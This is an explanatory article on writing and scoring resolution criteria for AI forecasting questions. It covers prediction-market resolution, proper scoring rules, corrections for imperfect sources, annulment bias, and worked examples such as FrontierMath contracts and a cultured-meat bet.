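# Designing resolution criteria for AI forecasts that resist stale and gamed indicators

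## How a forecasting question is written, resolved and scored

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a written rule for settling it later. Forecasters call this rule the resolution criteria. It states which outcome counts, by what date, and which source will be used to decide. "Will AI soon be good at mathematics?" is not a forecasting question, because two people could see the same events and still disagree about the answer. It would become one if it named a particular test, a passing mark, a date and a place to look up the result.

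People answer forecasting questions mainly on forecasting platforms and prediction markets. On a platform such as Metaculus, users state probabilities, the platform combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and each user builds up a score as outcomes come in. On a market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and outsiders read the price as a probability. In both, someone must declare an outcome before forecasts can be scored or contracts paid.

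### The parts of a question

*AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027*, a page on Struct, a website that lists prediction markets, reproduces the rule of a small Polymarket contract. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built to test AI models. The contract is three sentences long and has all the usual parts.

| Part | Its job | In the FrontierMath contract |
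|---|---|---|
| Headline | Gives the topic at a glance | An AI model scores at least 90% on FrontierMath before 2027 |
| Underlying event | The fact about the world that the asker wants forecast | Unwritten; presumably, that AI has mastered very hard mathematics |
| Indicator and threshold | The published number that stands for the event, and the level it must reach | A score on the "FrontierMath Exam" of 90% or more |
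| Resolution source | The body or page that publishes the indicator | Epoch AI |
| Deadline | The last moment that counts | December 31, 2026, 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time |
| Fallback clause | What happens if the source fails | "A consensus of credible reporting" may also serve |
| Resolver | Applies the criteria and declares the outcome | Polymarket's proposal-and-dispute process |

Some of these parts are ambiguous. The fallback clause doesn't specify when press reports replace Epoch AI as the source, or which prevails if they disagree. The rule also doesn't mention FrontierMath's tiers of difficulty. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 98% on the second version of Tier 4, the hardest tier. Most people would probably call that a Yes, but a trader holding No could argue that one tier is not the whole exam and that the rule doesn't cover revised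 versions.

Other writers closed these gaps with a sentence or two. The contract in Struct's listing *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 70% on the FrontierMath* counts only Tiers 1–3 results on Epoch AI's own leaderboard. In Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, an updated Tier 4 of comparable difficulty will replace the old one.

The reading time and the tie-break rule can need just as much care. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026) concerns Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by crowdsourced evaluation. The question uses the ranking at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on May 29, 2026, breaks ties by score and then by number of votes, and excludes models marked "Preliminary". If Arena changes how it presents the data, the only fallback is that "further instructions will be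 provided", and a forecaster in February cannot put a probability on unwritten instructions.

### From opening to resolution

On Metaculus, any logged-in user can propose a question, and volunteer moderators ask for revisions before it goes live. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend political scientist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether its criteria were met. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" is unlikely to pass, since the clairvoyant would first have to ask how to tell goals the creators supplied from goals they didn't.

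A question has three dates: when it opens for forecasts, when it closes to them, and when it later resolves. One Metaculus question concerned the highest FrontierMath Tier 4 score as of April 30, 2026. Forecasting closed on March 31 with a median of 45.2% from only seven forecasters, and the result was 40%. Metaculus displays an estimated resolution date, but the date in the text of the criteria is binding. Metaculus strongly discourages editing a question after it opens, because people have already forecast on the old wording. Only the platform's administrators can resolve a public question.

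*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) explains that Polymarket also controls which questions go live. Users suggest a title and a resolution source, and offer evidence that people want to trade. The exchange can then create shares in pairs. If one trader bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No, the exchange locks up the combined dollar and issues one share to each trader.

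When the outcome seems known, anyone can propose it to Polymarket by posting a bond, typically 750 dollars. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands. A first objection leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token. A disputed resolution takes four to six days in all. Once the question is resolved, each winning share pays one dollar and each losing share pays nothing.

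Kalshi's own staff decide the outcome by applying the contract's terms to data from the named source. This takes from one hour to more than twelve, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* page, but staff may wait longer if the source delays or revises its figures, according to its *Market FAQs*. In the contract terms Kalshi has filed with its US regulator, "Underlying" means the data that one looks up, which is the indicator, not the underlying event.

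### What a market price is

A trader who thinks a contract that pays one dollar has a 25% chance of paying out values it at 25 cents, and expects to profit on average by buying it for less. Kalshi's *How to read probabilities* therefore treats a price of 25 cents as a 25% chance. In mid-May 2026, Struct recorded trades in Yes shares of the FrontierMath contract at 20 to 23 cents, which implies a chance of 20% to 23%.

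Reading a contract's price as a probability is a good approximation with known errors. One is that backing and opposing an event have separate prices. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi inflation contract that cost 32 cents to back and 72 cents to oppose at the same moment, four cents more than the dollar the pair would pay. A price can also differ from traders' average belief. The paper cites Charles Manski's result that if risk-neutral traders put all their wealth into their preferred side, a price of *p* is compatible with an average belief anywhere from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². At 21 cents, the range is 4% to 38%. Under other assumptions about how much people stake, and with beliefs spread symmetrically, the price equals the average belief.

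Market prices have predicted outcomes better than Manski's bounds suggest. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan studied more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found that they were fairly accurate, and more so as closing time approached. The main distortion was that low prices overstated the chance of unlikely events, and buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money.

Traders' payouts also depend directly on the resolver's decision and only indirectly on the event. The 21-cent price in May reflected both the chance that a model would reach 90% and the chance that the resolver would accept the tier on which it did so.

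### How forecasters are scored

Platforms that collect probabilities need a formula to grade them. Let *q* be the probability a forecaster gave to Yes, and let *o* be 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No. The Brier score is the squared error:

Brier score = (*q* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the FrontierMath contract a 21% chance of resolving Yes scores 0.21² = 0.044 if it resolves No and 0.79² = 0.624 if it resolves Yes. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. The Metaculus community's combined forecast scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021.

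The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Log score = ln(*q*) if Yes, ln(1 − *q*) if No

With the logarithmic score, higher is better and zero is perfect. The same 21% forecast scores ln(0.79) = −0.24 on a No and ln(0.21) = −1.56 on a Yes. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. The 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher than the other if right and 2.3 lower if wrong.

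The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. The expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. The expected logarithmic score, *p* ln(*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), is largest when *q* = *p*.

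Plausible scoring formulas can fail this test. Suppose the score were the probability given to the correct outcome, and the question were whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster would answer 17% and expect a score of 0.72. Answering 5% would raise the expected score to 0.80, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

Metaculus bases its Baseline and Peer scores on the log score. The Baseline score is scaled so that, on a yes/no question, a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. An 80% forecast scores +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No. The Peer score measures how far a forecaster's log score is above or below everyone else's on the same question. Metaculus averages both scores over the whole period the question was scheduled to be open, so an early forecast counts for longer than a late one.

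If a question resolves early, the remaining days enter the average as zeros. This annoys people who were right, but it discourages gaming on questions that can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end, such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" and the FrontierMath question. Without the zeros, a forecaster could score better by answering close to 100% at first and lowering the number later.

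### Ambiguous and annulled questions

Since April 2023, Metaculus has used two labels for questions that end without a Yes or a No. It labels a question "Ambiguous" when what happened is unclear, because reports conflict or the expected data source has disappeared. It labels a question "Annulled" when the question itself is unclear even though what happened is clear, because the criteria don't say how to resolve that outcome or because events overturned an assumption behind them, such as that a data source would keep its methodology. Forecasters get no score in either case, so "annulment" in the broad sense covers both.

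A chess market on Polymarket fits the second label well. Saguillo and colleagues note that Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi both won the 2024 World Blitz Championship, but the market's design allowed only one outcome to be true. The market therefore could not represent the result, even though nobody doubted it.

Metaculus justifies annulling (cancelling) questions on grounds of fairness. It compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers reach different but equally reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. But annulment can also distort forecasts. Some questions can realistically end only in Yes or annulment. Forecasters are then scored only if the answer is Yes, so their best strategy is to report nearly 100% whatever they believe. Most questions that reach their end are not annulled, but it happens regularly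 enough that Metaculus publishes a list of common causes.

### Stale, gamed and ambiguous criteria

When a question is annulled, forecasters can at least see that something went wrong. Often a question resolves to a definite answer and everyone gets a score, but the answer doesn't accurately reflect the underlying event. This happens in three ways.

A stale indicator reflects an earlier state of the world. The evaluation group METR publishes a "time horizon", the length of software task (in human working time) that AI models complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the time horizon at the 80% rate was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. METR did not add a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model until May 8, so a question that used the May 1 figure would have left Mythos out.

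A gamed indicator is one that somebody has moved without a matching change in the underlying event. The opportunity is easy to find: OpenAI, whose models compete on FrontierMath, commissioned and owns 300 of its problems and has access to the solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses. (That is a reason for care in choosing a source, and no evidence that OpenAI gamed its score.)

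Criteria are ambiguous when they allow more than one answer for what happened. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% on a reasoning benchmark with one harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with another. A question that set a 90% threshold without naming a harness could therefore resolve as yes or no. Confusingly, Metaculus labels such a question "Annulled" rather than "Ambiguous", because the facts are clear and the wording is at fault.

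When a question leaves a term undefined or depends on a publication schedule, forecasters' scores come to depend on something they were not trying to predict. Someone who correctly judged AI's progress in mathematics can score worse than someone who guessed how the resolver would read "FrontierMath Exam". Readers are worse off because they mostly see a headline and a percentage. They take the percentage to be the chance of the underlying event and cannot tell how much of it reflects the publication schedule or the missing definition.

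## What scoring rewards when the source and the event differ

Proper scoring rules don't protect readers from this mistake. They reward forecasters for giving the true probability of whatever the resolver declares, and the resolver normally takes the answer from the named source. A careful forecaster therefore predicts what the source will report.

Traders on the betting exchange Tradesports bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had left North Korean airspace, and the department treated that information as secret. Tradesports therefore resolved the contract No, as Gil recounts in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021).

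### The best forecast of an imperfect source

Let *p* be a forecaster's probability that the underlying event happens. Let *a* be the source's false-positive rate, the chance that it reports Yes when the event hasn't happened. Let *b* be its false-negative rate, the chance that it reports No when the event has happened. A Yes report can come about in two ways: the event happens and the source picks it up, or the event doesn't happen and the source reports it anyway. Adding the two probabilities gives

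*r* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting *r*, the probability that the named source will show a success. Suppose a question asks whether some AI model will reach a given level of ability by the deadline, and names a leaderboard as its source. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a model will reach that level. If one does, the forecaster expects the leaderboard to miss it 30% of the time, perhaps because the developer never submits the model or the result appears too late. If none does, the forecaster expects the leaderboard to show a false success 2% of the time. Then *r* = 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.428, or about 43%.

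Forecasters who ignore the difference between the source and the event get worse expected scores. The expected Brier score of a report *q* is now (*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*). Reporting 42.8% gives an expected score of 0.245. Reporting 60%, the forecaster's honest probability for the event, gives 0.274, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

Gil points out that a gap between the source and the event hurts either the asker or the forecasters. If forecasters expect the gap, their forecasts are no longer about what the asker wanted to know. If they don't, the asker gets useful forecasts but the forecasters get bad scores. Gil thinks the missile contract mostly hurt the traders, who seem to have priced it as if the Pentagon would confirm any launch.

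Sometimes the source's statement is itself the event, as in Metaculus's example of how many electoral votes a candidate will win according to the Electoral College. In that case *a* and *b* are zero by definition. But someone who asks about COVID-19 deaths "according to the CDC" presumably cares about deaths and accepts the agency's count as an approximation. Metaculus concedes that many questions don't make clear which kind they are. Its administrators may replace a source they judge to be wrong, unless the question's text rules that out. This lowers the error rates, but forecasters then have to guess how often the administrators will step in. A sentence in the criteria can settle the matter by stating either that the source's figure counts even if it is wrong or that the resolver may correct it.

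### Recovering the probability of the event

A reader who knows the error rates can work backwards from the forecast:

*p* = (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With the same numbers, (0.428 − 0.02) / 0.68 = 0.60. But the answer depends heavily on *b*, which the reader usually has to guess. The table keeps the forecast at 42.8% and the false-positive rate at 2%.

| Reader's guess at the false-negative rate | Implied probability of the event |
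|---|---|
| 0% | 42% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 60% | 107% |

Because the last line is impossible, the reader can infer that the forecasters must have had a lower rate in mind. The other lines don't allow that inference. Past cases are only of limited help because there are rarely many of them. If a source missed three of the last ten events, the 95% confidence interval for its false-negative rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which covers nearly the whole table.

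The division also magnifies small errors. At these rates, an error of one percentage point in the forecast becomes 1.5 points in the result. If the source misses 70% of events and reports Yes in 10% of cases where the event didn't happen, the same error becomes five points. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the source is equally likely to report Yes whether or not the event happened, so the event's probability can't be recovered from the forecast.

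Members of a crowd forecast may disagree about the source as well as the event. Someone who believes the event has a 46% chance and the source misses 10% of successes will enter almost the same number as someone who believes the figures are 60% and 30%, and the median doesn't distinguish between these beliefs. An asker can make the inversion less speculative by also asking forecasters to estimate *a* and *b*, although those answers are hard to score.

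### Annulment that depends on the outcome

Forecasts can drift away from the event even when the source is perfect, if the platform sometimes annuls the question. Forecasters get no score on an annulled question, so they can ignore every future in which that happens. Suppose the platform annuls a share *y* of the cases that would have been Yes and a share *n* of those that would have been No. The best forecast is then the probability of Yes given that the question survives:

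*r* = *p*(1 − *y*) / [*p*(1 − *y*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *n*)]

Of 100 questions like the one above, each with a 60% chance of Yes, about 60 would be Yes and 40 No. If the platform annuls half of the Yes cases and none of the No cases, 30 Yes and 40 No remain. The best forecast is 30/70, or 43% again. This could happen if an AI benchmark's owner tends to retire it once models do very well and the criteria don't cover retirement.

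A market that refunds all stakes when a question is annulled has the same bias. A trader who pays *c* for a Yes share gains 1 − *c* if the question resolves Yes, loses *c* if it resolves No, and breaks even if it is annulled. The fair price is therefore also the probability of Yes given that the question is not annulled.

Annulment doesn't harm the forecast if it is equally likely under both outcomes, because *y* = *n* gives *r* = *p*. Lehmann (2024) concludes from this, in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, that people forecasting whether ten studies will replicate still have reason to be truthful if there is only a chance that someone will repeat one of them. A platform with AI questions that are expensive to settle could therefore pick a few at random after forecasting closes, investigate them thoroughly and annul the rest. The choice has to be random because *y*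 and *n* differ again if staff investigate only the questions where something seems to have happened.

In the extreme case, a question can only resolve Yes or be annulled. Then *n* = 1, so the formula gives 100% for any *p* above zero. Metaculus had this problem with a question on whether any prediction market would cause users to lose at least a million dollars before 2023. A prominent report of such a loss could have justified a Yes, but establishing a No would have required investigating every prediction market. Metaculus annulled the question, and its policy is to annul questions with this flaw even if the event clearly happens. Otherwise, experienced users would learn to push their forecasts towards Yes whenever they saw such a question.

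The flaw can also appear while a question is still open. Another Metaculus question asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some probably had by February, but there was no clear evidence of how many. Metaculus could not just wait for a clearer case later in the year, because from then on the question could only resolve as Yes or Ambiguous.

Asking for the probability of a disaster can create the opposite bias. Lehmann describes a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The employee won't be paid if the firm fails, so answering zero maximizes their expected pay. The same incentive applies to forecasts of a global catastrophe.

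Criteria can often avoid having Yes and annulment as the only outcomes by setting a default, such as "resolves No unless one of these outlets reports a qualifying loss by January 31". This produces more false negatives, because some real losses will go unreported, but it is usually better than annulment. A forecast under the default still depends on the forecaster's belief about the event. If the question can only resolve Yes or be annulled, the best forecast is 100% whatever the forecaster believes, so it carries no information.

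Gil describes another remedy. The prediction market Augur let traders buy a contract that paid out if a question turned out to be invalid. In the example above, the fair prices would be 30 cents for Yes, 40 cents for No and 30 cents for Invalid. Readers would see the risk of annulment, but they would still need to know that all of it came from the Yes side. The design also gave people a reason to write bad questions. Scammers profited from an early version of Augur by creating invalid ones.

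### Why retroactive closing breaks properness

After learning the outcome, a platform sometimes moves a question's closing date back to just before the event. Metaculus calls this retroactive closure. Forecasters like it because it removes the zero scores for the remaining days. But it gives early forecasts more weight when the event comes early, and many questions can only resolve early as Yes.

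Suppose a question runs for two months, with one forecast a month. The event has a 20% chance of happening in the first month and, if it doesn't, a 25% chance in the second. The honest opening forecast is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 40%. With retroactive closing, the opening forecast is the forecaster's whole score if the event happens in the first month, and half of it otherwise. The weight on Yes is then 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × ½ = 0.30, which equals the weight on No, 0.60 × ½ = 0.30, so the best opening forecast is 50%. If the second month is instead scored as zero when the event happens in the first, the opening forecast is half the score in every case, and the best forecast is the honest 40%.

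The distortion is larger for questions with longer time windows. If an event has a 5% chance of happening in each of twelve months, the honest opening forecast is 46%, but the one that scores best on average under retroactive closing is 75%.

Metaculus allows retroactive closing only when the timing of an event is unknown and has no bearing on the outcome. A rocket launch qualifies, because a delay changes how much the opening forecast counts by the same amount whether the rocket flies or explodes. A snap election doesn't qualify, because governments tend to call one when they expect to win. A question on when the number of working satellites in orbit would pass 5,000 didn't qualify either, although its terms included retroactive closing. Metaculus now ignores such terms when it resolves questions. Most questions about AI milestones are of the form "Will this happen before that date?", so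 they should not close retroactively either.

Platforms can get such details wrong on a large scale. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule then used by Good Judgment Open and other Cultivate Labs platforms was not proper.

### Correcting the score for known errors

Instead of leaving readers to invert the forecast, a platform can change the score so that forecasters do best by reporting *p*. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show how to do this for any proper scoring rule. Write *S*(*q*, 1) for the ordinary score of a forecast *q* if the event happened and *S*(*q*, 0) for its score if it didn't. The platform sees only the source's report, and gives these scores:

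If the source reports Yes: [(1 − *a*) *S*(*q*, 1) − *b* *S*(*q*, 0)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

If the source reports No: [(1 − *b*) *S*(*q*, 0) − *a* *S*(*q*, 1)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Each line starts from the score for the reported outcome and subtracts some of the score for the opposite outcome. The weights make the source's errors cancel out on average.

For a forecast of 60%, the ordinary Brier score is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.30, the corrected score is (0.98 × 0.16 − 0.30 × 0.36) / 0.68 = 0.072 after a Yes report and (0.70 × 0.36 − 0.02 × 0.16) / 0.68 = 0.366 after a No report. If the event does happen, the source reports Yes 70% of the time, so the average is 0.70 × 0.072 + 0.30 × 0.366 = 0.16. That is exactly what the forecaster would have scored against the truth. The correction reverses the ranking of the two candidate forecasts (lower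 is better):

| Forecast | Expected Brier score against the source | Expected corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.274 | 0.240 |
| 42.8% | 0.245 | 0.270 |

To use the formula, a platform has to know both error rates, and they must not add up to 1. If it gets them wrong, forecasters score best by reporting the probability that the reader's inversion would give with the same wrong rates. A platform that set *b* at 10% when it was really 30% would get forecasts of 46%. With the correction, the platform has to estimate the error rates instead of the reader. It probably has better records, but still few past cases.

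The source's errors must also be independent of what the forecaster knows, given whether the event happened. Suppose a forecaster hears that a laboratory will never submit its model to the leaderboard. They may still believe the model has a 60% chance of being good enough, but they know the source will report No, so their best forecast under the corrected score is 0%. This condition is hard to meet in AI forecasting because laboratory employees and people who follow the leaderboards closely often know such things.

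Even when all the assumptions hold, the corrected scores are noisier. Liu and colleagues show that their variance grows with 1/(1 − *a* − *b*)². At the rates in the example, the variance is 2.2 times that of scores computed directly against the source, so a platform would need roughly twice as many questions to measure a forecaster's average score as precisely. With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.70, it would need 25 times as many.

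The method can even do without an outside source. The platform takes another forecaster's report as a stand-in for the truth and estimates its error rates from the pattern of agreement over many questions. An earlier version, by Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, sets out the equations. If a share *π* of the questions are truly Yes, the chance that *k* randomly chosen forecasters all say Yes is

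*π*(1 − *b*)*ᵏ* + (1 − *π*)*aᵏ*

Measuring this for one, two and three forecasters gives three equations for the three unknowns. The platform also has to know whether the true answer is more often Yes or No, because otherwise it can't tell honest forecasters from a crowd that reversed every answer.

Liu and colleagues tested their version on 14 sets of real forecasts, where it tracked true accuracy better than other methods that don't use the outcome. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes applying the method to forecasts of whether scientific claims would hold up, when most of the claims would never be retested. But the method assumes that the questions are alike and that forecasters' errors are independent. AI forecasters mostly read the same announcements and benchmark results, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

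### Scoring without a source

There is no usable source for some questions, such as how much a given safety rule would reduce accident risk or how AI will have affected employment by 2100. Researchers have proposed many ways to score answers to such questions by comparing them with other people's answers, and Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them.

The simplest method is to pay people when their answers match. This rewards them for guessing what most others will say. In Lehmann's example, a player is asked to label a photo of a lynx and recognises the animal as an Iberian lynx. Few other players will know that, so the player does better to write "lynx".

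To make matching more informative, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into separate groups and scoring each forecaster on how close they come to the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and come close to the truth should report their own best estimate of the truth.

Suppose three people must forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million and careful modelling suggests 500 million. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, because nobody gains by changing alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the careful modelling, and expects others who do it to reach the same answer.

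Private information is another weak point. A forecaster who has read an obscure report should ignore it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large groups make this unlikely: if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This argument works for obscure public documents but not for a laboratory's unpublished results, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding.

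Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices later that month. One group could win money for accuracy, measured by the Brier score. The reciprocal scoring group could win money for coming close to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. A control group could win money only by lottery. The median standardized error (lower is better) was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. When the researchers compared full ranges of forecasts and not just central estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61, *p* = 0.03).

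This is encouraging, but Lehmann notes that it wasn't quite a test of the proposed method. The participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel they had reason to think was much better informed, and the panel was competing on accuracy against real outcomes. Two groups of equals predicting each other might behave differently, and skilled forecasters might be better at colluding. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's forecasts of how 13 US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies that weren't adopted, so the agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

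Peer prediction scores each report by how well it predicts another person's report, using a model of how people with different information should update their beliefs. In theory, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each person's best strategy is to be honest if everyone else is. But other equilibria can give equal or higher scores. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a very simple version over many rounds. They soon learned to coordinate on untruthful answers that paid better, while a group on flat pay told the truth more often. The experiment made cheating easy and honesty effortless, so flat pay might work less well where a good answer takes hours of research.

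The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

Score for an answer = ln(actual share giving it / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and accurate predictions earn a separate reward. If 30% of people answer Yes when the predicted share was 20%, each Yes scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. Each No scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, although No was the majority answer. The serum therefore doesn't simply reward siding with the majority, but it too has untruthful equilibria in which scores are at least as high as when everyone is honest.

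Most experiments on the serum tested the effect of telling participants that honest answers would earn the most, usually without explaining the scoring. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method", and it works quite well. In one experiment, people who had to give real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. Those who were told that honest answers would earn the most said 47%. This result supports making that statement, whatever the formula, but it is weak evidence for the serum itself. Experienced forecasters who can look up the formula may not believe the statement.

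Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these methods is still too sparse and weak to justify recommending them, and that ordinary proper scoring is better whenever the truth will become known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, but they too propose it as a supplement to ordinary scoring.

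The main objection is that a peer prediction score, as Liu and Chen put it, measures how a report correlates with other people's reports and doesn't reflect its quality against the truth. If most AI forecasters share a mistaken view of how fast companies will adopt a technology, they can all score well by repeating it. When a source misses 30% of events, someone can later count the misses and correct for them, but scoring forecasters on agreement with one another leaves no comparable record of the mistakes they share.

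## Defining the event so that edge cases have an answer

A question can resolve the wrong way even when its source is prompt and accurate, if the criteria describe something other than what the asker had in mind. Writers of AI questions ran into this problem early. The AI Forecasting Dictionary, an online glossary from a group called Parallel Forecast, offered them shared definitions. Its page *Best practices for question writing* sorts bad definitions into types that are still common.

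### How definitions fail

The simplest fault is a term with several meanings. The Dictionary's examples are "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "hardcoded knowledge", but ordinary verbs cause just as much trouble. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that sells AI forecasts, gives the question "Will Waymo expand to London?" "Expand" could mean that the driverless-car company issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these events may be months apart.

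Other definitions seem clear until something happens that the writer didn't provide for. Suppose a question resolves Yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. If an article then finds that the software makes fewer errors than people in business meetings but more in almost every other setting, the criteria don't settle whether the question resolves Yes.

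In a spurious resolution, the criteria give an answer, but for a reason the asker doesn't care about. One of the Dictionary's examples is whether a government will nationalise an AI lab by 2024. If the US government took over Ford to rescue its car business, and Ford also owned a self-driving research division, the answer would technically be Yes. In the earlier formula, a loose definition raises the false-positive rate *a* even when the source reports everything correctly.

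Questions about when someone will demonstrate an ability tend to have the opposite problem. The Dictionary gives the example of forecasting when an AI will be superhuman at the video game Angry Birds without hardcoded knowledge. Few researchers seemed interested in the yearly competition, and performance had even declined. The answer therefore depended on whether anyone with enough money and skill would try, and hardly at all on the game's difficulty. The Dictionary calls this a trivial pathway.

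Suppose there is an 80% chance that a serious team would succeed by the deadline if it tried, but only a 30% chance that one will try. The probability of Yes is 0.80 × 0.30 = 24%. If research advances made success certain for any serious team, the forecast would rise only to 30%, but if a company announced a serious attempt, it would rise to 80%. Readers who follow this forecast to learn about AI's abilities will therefore learn mostly about companies' plans.

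The same group tried to avoid this problem in a database of 76 AI questions. One question was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. Either a credible report of such a score on a named set of tasks would count, or a finding by a council of experts that a competent lab could, with 95% likelihood, build such a model if it tried. The second option makes the question about ability again, but it requires forecasters to predict the council's opinion of a test that nobody has run.

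A badly set threshold can spoil a question even when all its terms are clear. AI may be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before it can do 100%, because a few odd occupations (the Dictionary's example is underwater basket weaving) could resist automation for uninteresting reasons. A threshold can also be so extreme that the answer is obvious, as with a question about whether annual investment in AI research will stay below 100 trillion dollars.

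The Dictionary recommends thresholds that maximise uncertainty, where better information can improve a forecast most. Under the Brier score, perfect foresight would improve an honest forecaster's expected score by 0.25 if the probability is 50%, but by only about 0.01 if it is 99%. The recommendation is a sensible default for tracking progress, but it would exclude most questions about disasters, where the difference between 1% and 3% may matter a great deal. Someone who doesn't know which threshold is most uncertain can ask the same question at several.

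### The cultured-meat bet

In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made a bet on the Effective Altruism Forum about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. The proposition, which looks precise, was that by the end of 2021 a restaurant "regularly sells" an item made primarily of a cultured animal product, at a menu price below 100 dollars.

On December 19, 2020, 1880, a private members' club in Singapore, sold chicken nuggets that were about 70% cultured meat. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* gives the price as 23 Singapore dollars, about 17 US dollars, for two nugget dishes, which the producer sold at a loss. By mid-October 2021, the club had stopped offering the nuggets because of production delays.

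The price and the ingredient were therefore easy to check, but some of the ordinary words were ambiguous. Gil explains that "regularly" and "by" could refer to the period leading up to the end of 2021 or to any period before then. Supply was interrupted that autumn, so the two readings could give different answers. Someone could also object that a members' club isn't a restaurant. Another candidate, the test kitchen of a company called SuperMeat, initially gave its food away, so it arguably didn't "sell" anything. An arbiter eventually settled the bet but wasn't certain that the ruling was correct.

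A similar Metaculus question, *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017), doesn't have "regularly" in its headline, and it resolved Yes on the day of the Singapore sale. The bettors had a good reason to include "regularly", since a single publicity sale wouldn't show that cultured meat had reached the market. But a number would have been better, such as "on the menu on at least 60 days out of any 90 before January 1, 2022".

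A later Manifold question, *Will a cell cultured meat product be easily purchasable in the US*, did use numbers. More than five stores of a major grocery chain would count, as would more than ten specialty stores or online purchase with delivery. The question also listed cases that wouldn't count, including a piece of meat sold on eBay and a website with a waiting list. Such examples help a resolver judge unanticipated cases. A shop that rations sales, for instance, resembles the website with a waiting list.

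### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants get 4.5 hours on each of two days. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that an AI model had solved five of the problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

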